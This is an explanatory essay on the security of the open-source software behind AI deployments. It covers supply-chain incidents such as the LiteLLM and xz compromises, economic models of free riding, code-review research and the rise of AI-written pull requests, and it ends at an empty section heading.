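# Open-source security for AI infrastructure as a collective-action problem: vetting, vulnerability reporting and shared scanners

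## The shared software that AI systems run on, and who maintains it

Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may read, copy, change and redistribute. Companies that train or run AI models build largely on the same open-source projects, so a security hole in one project affects many organisations at once. Looking for these holes takes time and money and benefits every user, but any one user can skip the work and hope that others will do it, which economists call free riding. This makes the security of AI infrastructure a collective-action problem, in which a whole group wants a job done but each member has some reason to leave it to the rest. How bad the problem is depends on what the software is, who maintains it, and where people can check it before it reaches users.

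### The layers of a deployment

A company that runs a chat assistant on its own machines, using a model someone else has published, builds on PyTorch, the framework in which developers write and train neural networks. On top of PyTorch, the Hugging Face library Transformers adds ready-made definitions of more than 400 model architectures. The weights, the numbers that training produced, come as separate files, usually from the Hugging Face Hub, a public site for sharing models. The Hub held 2.96 million public models in August 2026, according to the analyst firm theCUBE Research, though 1.5% of the repositories accounted for 99.2% of the downloads.

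A model's weights can't be used until a program loads them. vLLM, a serving engine, loads the weights onto a company's processors and answers requests from many users at once. Ray, a cluster scheduler, spreads this kind of work over anything from one machine to thousands. LiteLLM, a gateway, gives the company's applications a single way to call models from many providers, and it usually holds the secret keys for those providers' paid services. Above the gateway, developers use agent frameworks such as LangChain to build programs that let a model use tools and work through a task in steps. The newest layer is agent skills, which are bundles of instructions, sometimes with code, that extend what an agent can do. Users can fetch skills from public collections such as ClawHub.

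Most of this code reaches users through the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public registry that distributes packages. LiteLLM had 114.0 million downloads from PyPI in the 30 days to 5 December 2026, according to pepy.tech's *litellm* page. The site's *transformers* page shows 149.6 million for Transformers over 30 days around June. These figures count downloads rather than users, and they include automated installs. A test system that reinstalls a library for every code change can add thousands. *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* (Luu, 2026) reports far fewer installs for vLLM, 5.6 million a month, but one vLLM installation may serve all of a company's customers.

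The layers also depend on one another. A dependency is a software component that another program needs in order to run. PyPI Stats' *vllm* page lists 57 direct dependencies for an older release of vLLM, including PyTorch, Transformers and Ray, and many of these have dependencies of their own. In *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined the code of 52 open-source language models and found 482 different packages. A small core of packages, including PyTorch, appeared in more than three quarters of the repositories, but 60.1% of the packages appeared in only one. Almost every AI developer has a stake in somebody checking the core packages. It is harder to say who in AI would think to check the rarely used ones, although some of them are surely popular elsewhere.

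### Who maintains it

A maintainer is a person with the authority to accept changes to an open-source project and publish its releases. vLLM calls most of its maintainers committers. Its *Committers* page lists 46 active committers, and more than 2,000 people have contributed to the project. Under vLLM's *Governance Process*, committers review other people's changes, answer bug reports and questions, and in most cases look after a particular part of the code. Past committers typically submitted 30 or more substantial changes before getting the role. Five lead maintainers settle disagreements and make the final decision on new committers.

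On paper, security is a small part of this work. The same governance document names five design values (performance, ease of use, wide coverage, readiness for production, extensibility), and security is not one of them. One of the 46 committers is the named owner for security, and he also covers structured output and the engine core. A separate team handles private reports of security flaws. According to vLLM's *Vulnerability Management* page, the team sorts the reports, works on each with the person who sent it, and coordinates the release of the fix with a public advisory.

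vLLM gives committer status to individuals and never to companies, and PyTorch has the same rule for its maintainers. Salaries are another matter. Luu, who works at the company Inferact, thanks 60 people for their work on vLLM's testing system. Fifteen of them are at Red Hat, seven each at Meta, NVIDIA and Inferact, and most of the rest at other technology companies. Two are independent. Partner companies also lend the project test hardware that would cost millions of dollars a year. So the picture of open source as the work of unpaid hobbyists fits this part of vLLM badly, whatever its truth for the small packages further down.

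A project's legal owner is often a foundation. According to *Driving the Future of Open Source AI* by the PyTorch Foundation, which is part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, the PyTorch Foundation now hosts six projects, including PyTorch, vLLM, Ray and Safetensors, a file format for model weights. vLLM came from the University of California, Berkeley, and Ray came from the company Anyscale in October 2025. *Ray is Joining The PyTorch Foundation* (Nishihara, Moritz and Stoica, 2025) listed xAI, Apple, Netflix and JPMorgan among Ray's users at the time. Such a foundation gives a project a neutral owner, but the maintainers still decide what goes into the code. Transformers and LiteLLM have stayed with the companies Hugging Face and BerriAI, respectively.

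### Honest mistakes and planted code

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the software should prevent, such as reading another customer's data. An exploit is a working way to use that flaw, usually a piece of code. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw.

In 2026, LiteLLM had an ordinary vulnerability, one that nobody had introduced on purpose. Every web request carries a Host header, a field that names the site the request is meant for, and the sender can write anything in it. According to LiteLLM's notice, an attacker who could reach the gateway might use a forged Host header to get into its management functions without logging in. Two outside researchers, Le The Thang and Kim Ngoc Chung, reported the flaw, and the developers fixed it in version 1.84.0. The flaw also received a CVE record, a public entry that gives a vulnerability a unique identifier.

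In March 2026, attackers with stolen credentials published two releases of the same project, LiteLLM, that collected passwords and keys from the machines that installed them. A package built or altered to do harm is called a malicious package. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), most malicious packages on PyPI are new uploads, often with a name close to that of a well-known project so that people who mistype the name will install them. Harmful code inside a package that people already use is more dangerous, because they have no reason to hesitate before installing it.

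The difference matters because planted code may never appear in the public source code. An honest mistake is in that source, where anyone can read it, and it harms nobody until someone finds it and writes an exploit. Planted code is deliberately hidden and can start working as soon as a user installs it. In *Security Townhall Updates*, the heads of LiteLLM, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), reported that no malicious code had reached the project's main source. It was only in the packages on PyPI, so no reviewer of the source could have caught it.

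Honest mistakes and planted code also last for very different lengths of time. In the packages that Liu and colleagues studied, half of the vulnerabilities stayed undisclosed for more than 56.2 months. PyPI quarantined the malicious LiteLLM releases about two and a half hours after the first upload. The comparison is rough because Liu and colleagues could count only the flaws that someone eventually found, and a conspicuous attack on a very popular package probably comes to light faster than most. Finding honest mistakes takes people who will read old code closely, while catching planted code takes someone who watches new uploads as they arrive.

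An attacker can submit a deliberate flaw that looks like an honest mistake. The person reviewing the change is then best placed to stop it.

### From a pull request to a running system

Suppose a contributor finds a way to make vLLM process images faster. She copies the code, makes her change, writes tests for it and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the change into the project. She is the first person responsible for checking it, since vLLM's contributor guide requires the human submitter to review every changed line and bars pull requests made by an AI agent alone. Contributors without write access may have at most six pull requests open at a time, which protects reviewers' limited attention.

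A reviewer then reads the change. vLLM requires approval from at least one committer, normally someone who knows that part of the code. Lead maintainers may merge trivial changes and urgent fixes directly, and they may override a failed test when the failure is unrelated to the change. Review is the only scheduled step at which a second person reads the source code and might notice a mistake or something planted deliberately. The chance of noticing depends on the reviewers' workload. vLLM merged 1,918 commits in June 2026, or about 64 a day, and according to its contributor guide, the team is small and has to prioritize some pull requests over others.

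The build pipeline is the set of automated jobs that test, package and publish a project. Light checks run on every pull request. Once a committer thinks the change is ready, a script picks the relevant jobs from a suite of 266 and runs them on machines with many kinds of processor. Project engineers and whoever is on call investigate the failures. These tests are good at catching code that crashes or gives wrong results, but they often miss security flaws because the flawed code still works correctly on ordinary input.

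The pipeline can also bring in code that no reviewer at vLLM has read. Luu describes a test that passed on a Monday and crashed that Wednesday, though nothing in vLLM's own changes explained it. The build had automatically picked up a new version of FlashInfer, one of the dependencies. The release wasn't malicious, but an attacker who controlled FlashInfer's releases could have introduced code the same way. The engineers now pin the exact version of every package that the tests use, including the dependencies of dependencies. They update the list from time to time and run the full test suite when they do.

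Every second Monday, a vLLM release manager picks the commit with the best test results and cuts a release candidate from it. The candidate has to pass the full test suite, a speed benchmark and a check of the models' accuracy. Luu describes no security check that it must pass, so a release can go out on schedule without anyone having considered its security, though people at vLLM may still consider security at other times. The pipeline then builds seven Python packages and eleven container images (bundles that hold a program with everything it needs to run), and the team briefly tries them out before publishing.

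The packages go to PyPI, which a notice on its *vLLM* page describes as "a repository for distributing packages, not a service for auditing them". PyPI's staff remove malware when they find it, but the registry receives 700 to 800 new projects a day, and outside security researchers do much of the monitoring by scanning uploads and reporting what they find. Ordinary users can also report packages. PyPI can automatically quarantine a package when reporters with a good record flag it.

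A registry can also offer evidence of where a file came from. PyPI supports attestations, which are verifiable records that tie a package to the pipeline that built or published it. vLLM's release 0.29.0 has no attestations, and its publisher did not use Trusted Publishing, which replaces long-lived upload passwords with credentials that expire quickly. Someone who downloads that release can confirm that the file matches the one on PyPI, but cannot tell from PyPI's page whether vLLM's own pipeline produced it. LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishing after the March attack.

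Users can check the software when they install it. An engineer, or more often a script, downloads vLLM from PyPI with all its dependencies. If the company keeps a lock file, a list of exact versions with a checksum for each file, it gets the same files it tested earlier. Without one, it may get the newest versions. PyPI estimated from download figures during the March attack that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installs fetched the latest version because no version was pinned.

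The contributor's faster image code then runs on somebody's servers, and whoever operates them is the last to check it. A user, the company FutureSearch, was the first to report the bad LiteLLM release to PyPI. For honest mistakes, the operator's main job is to notice that a patch exists and install it, and many do not. Among the repositories in the study by Liu and colleagues that listed their dependencies, 75.8% listed at least one version with a known vulnerability. These repositories held model code, and a good number were several years old, so the figure for live commercial systems may well be lower. Listing a vulnerable version also does not prove that an attacker could reach the flaw.

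SLSA, an industry framework for protecting software against tampering, sorts the threats along a path like this one into nine groups, and all nine apply to every dependency. No user can check all of that alone, so operators rely on simple rules about when to install. PyPI recommends a cooldown, a setting that refuses any release less than, say, three days old, so that researchers have time to spot planted code. But a cooldown can also delay patches for honest mistakes, since those are new releases too. Akrites' *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, an open letter that a group of technology companies published in June 2026, warns that attackers can use AI to work back from a published patch to the flaw and build an exploit. That makes three days a long time to wait for a patch. Dependabot and Renovate, two widely used updating tools, therefore skip the cooldown for security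 fixes by default, which helps as long as someone has marked the release as a security fix. The cooldown itself works only if other people examine new releases while cautious users wait; otherwise, it only delays the attack.

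## Why users of shared software spend too little on its security

Economists have worked out when someone will do a shared job, such as examining new releases, and when everyone will wait for someone else to do it. They start from the idea of a public good, which one person can use without leaving less for others and which it is hard to stop anyone from using. A security fix for vLLM is an example, because once the committers publish it, any company can install it, including companies that have never given the project time or money.

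Companies can benefit from the security of shared software without paying for it, which takes away their reason to pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* explains that one person's payment won't make an inadequate supply of a collective good adequate, and if the supply is already adequate, that person can have the good without paying.

### One audit and a thousand firms

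Suppose a thousand firms run the same serving engine, and a thorough security audit of it would cost $200,000. The audit would save each firm $5,000 by preventing break-ins. Together they would save $5 million, 25 times the audit's price, but a firm that bought it alone would lose $195,000, so nobody buys it. Forty firms could split the cost and break even, and if 41 split it, each would come out about $122 ahead. But any one of the 41 could drop out and keep the full $5,000 if the others still paid for the audit.

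In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that one member of a group will pay for a shared good, even if no one else does, when its own gain exceeds the full cost. None of the thousand firms meets this condition, because each would gain only $5,000 from the $200,000 audit. But a cloud provider with $300,000 at stake would buy the audit and come out $100,000 ahead, and the thousand firms would each gain their $5,000 without paying.

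Olson called this a privileged group, one in which at least one member gains enough to pay the full cost. He described the outcome as "exploitation" of the great by the small, though he conceded that the word's moral overtones were unfortunate. Privileged groups still buy too little security. Suppose a second audit, at the same price, would find half as much as the first. It would be worth $2.65 million to all users combined but only $150,000 to the cloud provider, which would turn it down.

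Without the cloud provider, the thousand firms are what Olson called a latent group, one so large that nobody notices whether a given member helps. He argued that a rational member of such a group contributes only in return for a selective incentive, meaning a reward for contributing or a penalty for not contributing. Some groups fall between these two cases because no member would pay alone, but the members are few enough to notice when one of them doesn't contribute. The companies on a software foundation's board might be such a group. Olson thought that these groups might or might not obtain the shared benefit, and that they would need some organization to get any of it.

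His broader conclusion, that larger groups do worse at furthering their common interests, has been disputed more. Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, objected that larger groups have more resources and more people who might contribute them. Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, modeled groups that compete for a prize and found that the larger group is more likely to win if the burden on each member rises steeply enough as the member gives more, even when the winners have to divide the prize among themselves. For example, a firm can easily spare an engineer for one hour but not for a thousand, so a thousand firms can supply those hours more easily than one firm can.

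The result applies only loosely to software security, which isn't much like a contest between lobbies. Still, it suggests that having many users isn't a problem in itself. The audit is an especially hard case because it is a single $200,000 expense. Work that people can do an hour at a time should attract more small contributions.

### How separate efforts combine

Economists had traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what everyone contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out two other possibilities. Under a weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution determines the amount, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain, while under a best-shot rule the largest does. Hirshleifer found that people fall short of the ideal amount by less under the weakest-link rule than under simple addition, and by more under the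 best-shot rule.

The economist Hal Varian applied this to computer systems in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. Two agents, here called firms 1 and 2, put in efforts x₁ and x₂, which a function F combines. F is x₁ + x₂ for total effort, the smaller of the two for weakest link, and the larger of the two for best shot. The system works with probability P(F), which rises with F but by less and less. A working system is worth vᵢ to firm i, and each unit of effort costs that firm cᵢ. Each firm therefore chooses its effort to maximize P(F) × vᵢ − cᵢ × xᵢ, and how much effort it is willing to make depends on its benefit-cost ratio, vᵢ/cᵢ.

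If every unit of effort removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, so that P = 1 − e^(−F), a firm working alone stops once the chance of failure falls to cᵢ/vᵢ. For example, if effort costs both firms 1 per unit and a working system is worth 10 to firm 1 and 5 to firm 2, then firm 1 working alone would stop at a 10% chance of failure and firm 2 at 20%.

Under total effort, firm 1 reduces the risk to 10%. Firm 2 would not have paid to get it that low, so it does nothing. Varian shows that, in general, the firm with the highest benefit-cost ratio does all the work and the others free-ride, even if one of them could do it more cheaply. The best level of risk for the two firms together is 6.7%. The gap grows with the number of users. With a hundred firms like firm 1, the risk stays at 10%, while the best level for the group is 0.1%.

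Firm 1 may not even do that much. If it can commit to doing nothing before firm 2 decides, firm 2 has to do the work and will stop at 20%. Firm 1 then ends up with 8.0, compared with 6.7 if it had done the work itself. Varian found that the system is never more reliable when firms move in turn than when they choose at the same time, and it is sometimes less reliable.

One firm does all the work in Varian's model partly because he assumes that every unit of effort costs the same. If each extra unit costs a firm more than the last, as in Esteban and Ray's model, several firms will do some of the work.

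Varian treats best shot as equivalent to total effort, with only the most interested firm contributing, which seems a little hasty. If firm 2 has already done its 20% job, firm 1 can improve on it only by redoing the whole job to a higher standard. With these numbers that isn't worth it, so the less interested firm may end up doing the work, and doing it less well than firm 1 would have.

Under the weakest-link rule, any effort beyond the other firm's is wasted, so the firms match each other. Firm 2 won't reduce the risk below 20%, so firm 1 won't either. They could also get stuck at any higher risk, including the level where neither does anything, because neither gains by doing more alone. Varian expects them to settle at 20%, since both prefer it to the worse outcomes, although 13.3% would be best for the pair. If the firms were identical, any number of them could reach the best level without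 outside intervention. But real firms differ, and the more of them a system depends on, the weaker the least motivated firm's incentive is likely to be.

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had people take turns in games with all three rules. The results strongly supported the predicted order, with the least free riding under weakest link and the most under best shot.

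Security work includes all three kinds. Finding a particular flaw is close to best-shot, because once one person has found it and reported it properly, a second discovery adds little. Guarding the credentials that can publish a release is weakest-link. The attackers who uploaded the malicious LiteLLM packages needed only one working way in, even if everyone else protected their passwords carefully. Steady maintenance, such as reviewing changes, updating dependencies and writing fixes, is mostly total effort, because the hours add up. Most real jobs are mixtures, and searching a large codebase is partly total effort because people who look in different places find different flaws.

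Where money should go depends on which kind of task it is. Giving more to the most careful holder of a release credential doesn't improve security. The money has to reach the least careful one, who may maintain a small package with no budget and have little to lose from a break-in at another company. A registry can also set a minimum for everyone. According to Sharma (2022), in *Open-Source Security*, PyPI announced that maintainers of its most downloaded 1% of projects, about 3,500, would have to protect their accounts with two-factor authentication. Some maintainers of very popular packages threatened to quit. In Varian's terms, that isn't so surprising, because they were being told to take a precaution that mostly benefits other people.

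Varian also considers an attacker, whose effort cancels out the defender's. If the defender has the lower ratio of cost to benefit, the attacker gives up, and the defender does just enough to deter further attacks. If the attacker has the lower ratio, the defender has to make as much effort as it can. Shared software makes the second case more likely because an attacker can profit from every company that runs the flawed code, while a company deciding how much to spend on defense usually counts only its own losses.

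### Many eyes

When thousands of people can read a program's code, each of them can assume that somebody else is reading it. Mistakes can then go unnoticed, despite the programmers' saying, which Eric Raymond made famous in the 1990s, that with enough eyes all bugs are shallow.

Andreas Diekmann's *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) describes a game that fits this situation well. Suppose n users are about to install the same new release. Vetting it costs c, and if at least one user vets it, every user gains b, which is more than c. They all decide at once, without talking to each other, and each skips the check with probability q.

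A user who checks gets b − c for certain. A user who skips gets b unless the other n − 1 users all skip too, which happens with probability q^(n−1). So skipping is worth b × (1 − q^(n−1)) on average. If everyone were sure to check, skipping would be better, and if everyone were sure to skip, checking would be better. When all the users behave alike, the game settles only where the two choices are worth the same:

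b − c = b × (1 − q^(n−1))

This gives q^(n−1) = c/b, and therefore q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)), which is the formula in Diekmann (1993). The chance that none of the n users checks is q multiplied by itself n times:

q^n = (c/b)^(n/(n−1))

If a check's cost, c, is a tenth of its benefit to each user, b, then with two users, each checks with a probability of 90%, and the chance that nobody checks is 1%. With ten users, each checks with a probability of only 23%, and the chance that nobody checks is about 7.7%. With a thousand users, that chance is almost 10%. It approaches c/b, or 10%, as the number of users grows, without exceeding it. Because checking and skipping are worth the same to each user, each can expect a net benefit of b − c, the same as from checking alone.

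In the audit example, one cloud provider with $300,000 at stake was sure to buy the $200,000 audit. If there are two such providers, each may wait for the other. Here c/b is two thirds, and by the same reasoning the chance that neither pays is 44%. Diekmann notes that the game also has outcomes in which exactly one player volunteers, but that players usually can't reach them without coordinating. Two large companies can easily coordinate over an audit, because it is a big, visible purchase. It is harder for users to coordinate over reviewing a routine release, when none of them can tell whether anyone else has read the code.

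So a large number of users doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked the code. The formula assumes that a single check is enough, but a subtle flaw may get past several competent readers before one notices it, so extra readers are useful if they really read the code. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) showed that assigning more people to the same job can make a system less reliable, because each relies on the others. The formula also leaves out people who enjoy finding flaws or build a career on it, and who may benefit from doing a check even after counting the effort.

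In laboratory versions of the game, larger groups haven't failed more often in the way the formula predicts. *Let George Do It*, an economics paper on the same game, notes that examples of large groups overcoming the problem aren't hard to find.

Log4Shell is probably the best-known flaw that many eyes missed. It was in Log4j, a free logging library that volunteers maintain. Sharma (2023) recounts in *Tragedy of the Digital Commons* that the flaw had been in the code since 2013 but became public only in December 2021, although Log4j was among the most widely used packages in the world. One disaster doesn't refute the idea that many eyes find bugs, and old flaws turn up in closed software too. Sharma thinks that open code is often more secure than closed code because the whole community can look for bugs, provided that enough people actually do.

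The formula suggests that making checks cheaper would help more than attracting more users. If the cost of a check falls from a tenth of its value to a hundredth, the chance that nobody checks is at most 1%, however many users there are.

### Code is free to copy, but attention is scarce

Any number of companies can copy PyTorch without leaving less of it for others, but maintainers' time is limited. When a vLLM committer spends an hour on one company's bug report, no other user gets that hour. Sharma therefore calls open source an impure public good, in which use depletes the maintenance but not the code. Sharma compares it to a road, which is free to drive on but needs more repairs as traffic grows.

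Sharma also writes of overuse and a tragedy of the commons, which describes some users better than others. A company can download vLLM without taking up any of its committers' time, but sending them ten reports a week and no fixes takes up a lot. Demands on maintainers are what wear out a project, and they tend to grow as it gets more popular. vLLM caps open pull requests, which is one way to ration its maintainers' attention.

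Olson expected groups that seek a public good to welcome newcomers, because more people can share the cost and nobody loses by it. He added that if newcomers use up some of the good, existing members will want them to pay at least enough to make up for it. An open-source project can't easily ask for that, because it has already given everyone permission to use the code.

Some security goods are easier to charge for. A project can warn ten companies about a flaw before announcing it publicly and leave out an eleventh that hasn't contributed. A good that members share and can keep from outsiders is a club good. Olson discusses the theory of clubs that the economist James Buchanan was then developing, in which the best number of members is limited and can be quite small. That fits early warnings, since every extra person who knows about an unfixed flaw might leak it. Such a club gives companies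 a selective incentive to contribute, which pooled response teams use. Everyone else benefits only when the fix is out.

### Who contributes to PyTorch

The theory may seem too pessimistic given the growth of PyTorch. Meta built the framework, gave it away and kept paying engineers to improve it. On this more optimistic view, the users of the big AI projects are a privileged group, in which a few very large companies have so much at stake that they pay for what they need, and smaller companies get it free.

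Contributions to PyTorch largely fit Olson's argument that those with the largest stake in a shared good supply a disproportionate share of it. Yue and Nagle (2025), in *Igniting Innovation*, sorted the code changes in PyTorch's repositories by employer, over the project's history until 2024. Meta's employees made 71% of the changes, other companies' employees 18%, and everyone else 11%. The last group was the largest, with 3,640 people, compared with 1,942 at Meta and 734 at other companies. Meta's share may be higher, since some of its staff probably used personal email addresses. Meta had an unusually large stake because it ran its own production systems on the newest PyTorch code.

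In September 2022, Meta handed PyTorch over to a new foundation. The Linux Foundation (2022) named AMD, Amazon's cloud business AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and NVIDIA as founding members alongside Meta. Yue and Nagle compared contributions before and after the change and, as a further check, used contributors to TensorFlow, Google's competing framework, as a control group. Participation by outside companies rose by about 25% and stayed up. The increase came from chip makers. Companies that build applications on PyTorch or offer it through their clouds contributed no more than before. Meta's own participation rose at first, then fell sharply.

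Yue and Nagle attribute the difference to what each kind of company stood to lose while Meta controlled the project. A chip maker has to write code that makes PyTorch run well on its chips, and Meta could have made that work worthless by dropping support for them. An application company only needs to be able to use PyTorch, which the license already guaranteed. The new arrangement therefore gave chip makers a reason to invest but changed little for ordinary users, who most resemble the thousand firms in the audit example. Yue and Nagle also warn that sharing control shifts incentives rather than creating them, because the original sponsor has less reason to invest once it has less say.

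None of this evidence measures security specifically. The 71% counts code changes of every kind, and the comparison of contributions before and after the handover stops in September 2023. A chip maker that writes PyTorch code for its own processors gets a benefit its competitors don't, which is a selective incentive in Olson's sense, but it gets no such advantage from finding a flaw that affects everyone.

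vLLM's corporate contributors seem to fit the same pattern, since several of them sell chips or services that depend on vLLM running well. Large companies plainly carry much of the development of the central AI projects. Their spending on the security of those projects is harder to see, and the small packages further down may have no Meta at all.

### The legal diagnosis and its weak points

Among legal scholars, Sharma makes the fullest case that this is a market failure, with free riding as only one cause. Another is that much of the harm from a flaw falls on people who had no say in choosing the software, such as a company's customers. In the audit example, each firm's $5,000 counts only its own losses. If each firm's customers would also gain $5,000, the audit would be worth $10 million in total, but the firms would have no more reason to buy it. Sharma also points out that buyers often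 can't tell which open-source components a product contains or what state they are in.

Sharma is most critical of the companies that sell those products. They tend to hear about flaws in their own code from customers and researchers, Sharma argues, but find flaws in open-source components only if they look for them. Few customers associate those components with the seller, so neglecting them does little damage to its reputation. Sharma sees the sellers as the "least cost avoider", the party that could prevent the harm most cheaply, and would make them legally responsible for finding and patching flaws.

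Economists and philosophers have given reasons to doubt parts of this diagnosis, though they weren't responding to Sharma. Harrison and Hirshleifer started from the observation that people free-ride far less than traditional theory predicts, so a company that could free-ride doesn't necessarily do so. Libertarians object more generally, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a state with the power to solve free-rider problems can also use it for purposes the same argument wouldn't justify.

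Varian argues that making the least-cost avoider pay for every failure works when security depends on everyone's total effort, because it is then efficient for one party to do all the work. It doesn't work in general for weakest-link tasks, where one careless person can undo everyone else's care. For those tasks, Varian concludes that a court has to set a standard of care and charge whoever falls short of it.

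## Pull-request review: checking changes before they are merged

Open-source projects already enforce their own standard of care. Someone other than the author usually has to read and approve a change before it is merged. Thousands of people could read the code, but review gives the job to one or two named people, so they can't assume that someone else will do it.

### From submission to merge

Contributors to vLLM sign off each commit to certify that they have the right to submit the code. The maintainers also expect them to follow the project's style rules and include tests. Contributors should open a design discussion before submitting a major architectural change of more than about 500 lines. Otherwise, the maintainers may not review it.

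The project then assigns a reviewer, who is supposed to update the author every two or three days. If the reviewer wants changes, the author revises the code and asks for another review. A reviewer with write access, or a contributor on a trusted list, can start the expensive tests early. The author can start them only after a reviewer has approved the change or marked it as ready. Once the change is approved and passes the tests, a committer merges it.

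Most of what reviewers catch has little to do with security. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) summarizes earlier research which found that most of the defects they catch make code harder to understand or modify, and don't affect what it visibly does. The hardest part of reviewing is understanding a change in its context. Farrag studied 92,042 review comments on pull requests written by AI agents and found that at least 6.5% pointed to something elsewhere in the project, such as an existing function that the author could have reused. A reviewer needs to know the project well to write that kind of comment. Farrag also cites a study in which modules had more defects after release when more of their reviewers lacked expertise in them.

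### How often review catches security flaws

To calculate what share of flaws reviewers catch, researchers would need to know about every flaw that reviewers missed, including those nobody has found yet. The available studies measure easier things. *Security Defect Detection via Code Review* (2023) looked at four projects from OpenStack, which makes cloud software, and Qt, a toolkit for building applications. A keyword search selected 20,995 review comments, and a manual check found that only 614 of them, or 2.9%, concerned security. Most changes probably contain no security flaw to comment on, so the low percentage doesn't show that the reviewers were careless.

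Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, compared 516 reviews that caught a security flaw with 374 that let one through, all from Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system. They found the successes by searching 404,878 reviews for security terms, and the failures by tracing 239 known flaws back to the changes that introduced them. The share of successes in the sample, 58%, therefore depends on how well each search worked and should not be read as the rate at which reviewers catch flaws.

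The comparison is more useful for showing which flaws get through. Reviewers tended to catch flaws visible in a few lines, such as a call to an unsafe function. They tended to miss flaws that show up only when the code runs, such as a failure to check input, or that can be spotted only by understanding a large part of the program, such as errors in how it manages logins. The forged Host header that could let attackers into LiteLLM's management functions looks like the kind of flaw reviewers tended to miss. Gateways and serving engines handle requests from many users, so they contain a lot of code where such flaws can occur.

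Reviewers were also less likely to catch a flaw when the change touched many directories, and more likely when the review took longer. Surprisingly, developers who had done more reviews missed more flaws. Paul and colleagues' data can't show why, but the most experienced reviewers may have had the most to review.

### Earned trust and the xz backdoor

Projects usually give people authority based on their past contributions, as vLLM does with its committers. This record is good evidence of skill but weaker evidence of good intentions, because an attacker can also write useful code for a while.

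An attacker gained the ability to merge changes into xz, a compression library that many Linux systems depend on. Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), a person using the name Jia Tan sent a harmless patch in October 2021, followed by more. In 2022, other accounts, probably fake, complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to hand over the project. Jia Tan could merge changes directly by the end of that year and published a release in March 2023.

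In February 2024, Jia Tan added the harmful code to the public repository inside compressed test files, which a reviewer can't read as text. These didn't stand out, because a compression library has good reason to keep odd-looking test files. A modified build script unpacked and installed the hidden code. Jia Tan put this script only in the release archive, the bundle that Linux distributions download and build, so someone could have read every line of source code in the repository without seeing it. Release archives often contain a few generated files that aren't in the repository, so an extra script wasn't suspicious in itself.

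On some Linux systems, the backdoor got into the SSH server, which administrators use to log in remotely, and let the attacker run commands without logging in. The developer Andres Freund noticed that logins were using a lot of processor time. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) reported that a failed login took 0.8 seconds with the backdoor and 0.3 without it. He published his findings on 29 March, when the compromised versions had not spread much beyond pre-release Linux distributions.

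A rule that two people must approve every change would have made the attack harder, though perhaps not by much, because one of xz's two maintainers was the attacker. A ban on files that reviewers can't read, which PyPI now recommends, would have been a bigger obstacle. The attack also took more than two years of work. AI agents can now write useful patches with little effort, so the next attacker may be able to build up a good record much faster, or in many projects at once.

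### Running a stranger's code

Before a project merges a pull request, its build pipeline usually runs the proposed code to test it, so a stranger can run their own code on the project's machines. This is reasonably safe if the machine is temporary and holds nothing valuable, and GitHub by default withholds a project's secrets from tests of outside contributions.

Some automated jobs need more access. For example, a job that labels new pull requests needs permission to edit them. GitHub's pull_request_target setting lets these jobs run with the project's own permissions. If such a job also runs something a stranger controls, the stranger may be able to steal the project's credentials before anyone has read the pull request. Shared caches, which store files for later jobs to reuse, carry a similar risk because an attacker who can alter a cached file may get it into the next release. PyPI warns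 projects against both practices.

In December 2024, a similar attack hit Ultralytics, a popular Python library for computer vision. According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), the attacker compromised the project's automated jobs on GitHub and targeted the cache those jobs used to build releases. The project's own pipeline then published packages containing malicious code. Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024), in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*, found that the code mined cryptocurrency on victims' computers and that the packages were available for more than 12 hours.

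Ultralytics was already using Trusted Publishing, and the first malicious releases had genuine attestations. They correctly showed that the packages came from the project's pipeline, which the attacker had compromised. The attestations also helped investigators rule out a stolen token as the means of uploading those packages. The attacker then published a second round with an old PyPI token that the project had never revoked. Those releases had no attestations and no matching activity in the repository, so a user who required attestations would have avoided only the second round.

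vLLM's practice of holding back its main tests reduces this kind of exposure, provided that whoever starts them looks at the code first. The project gives a different reason, which is that it has limited computing power.

### AI-written pull requests

Opening a pull request with an AI agent now takes seconds, but GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* notes that reviewing one still takes a person about as long as ever. Developers merged about 25 million pull requests across GitHub in January 2023 and now merge more than 90 million a month.

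Hugging Face's *Extracting Signal from the Noise* (2026) reports that AI-written pull requests to Transformers rose from about 44 a month in the third quarter of 2025 to 167 in April 2026. After someone filed a request for one routine change across many model files, 39 people sent nearly identical pull requests, each for a different file. At 20 minutes each, reviewing them would take a maintainer 13 hours, for work that could have been a single pull request. Most of these contributors mean well, and many are students or junior developers who can't tell whether their agent's code is right.

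webpack, a widely used tool for building websites, has a name for unreviewed AI output that someone sends to a project. webpack's *AI policy* calls it an "extractive contribution", because it extracts design and review work from the maintainers. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (2026) describes the result as a tragedy of the commons. That term fits poorly when a company merely downloads vLLM, but it fits here, since each submission uses up reviewers' time and the sender pays almost nothing for it.

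Hugging Face also tried to make use of the flood of pull requests. It had agents group similar ones, combine them and merge hundreds into a separate copy of Transformers. Three small models scored exactly the same on three benchmarks with this copy as with the ordinary version. This is encouraging evidence that the changes didn't accidentally break anything, but it tells us little about security, because a flaw that lets in an attacker wouldn't change a benchmark score.

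### Acceptance rates and who does the accepting

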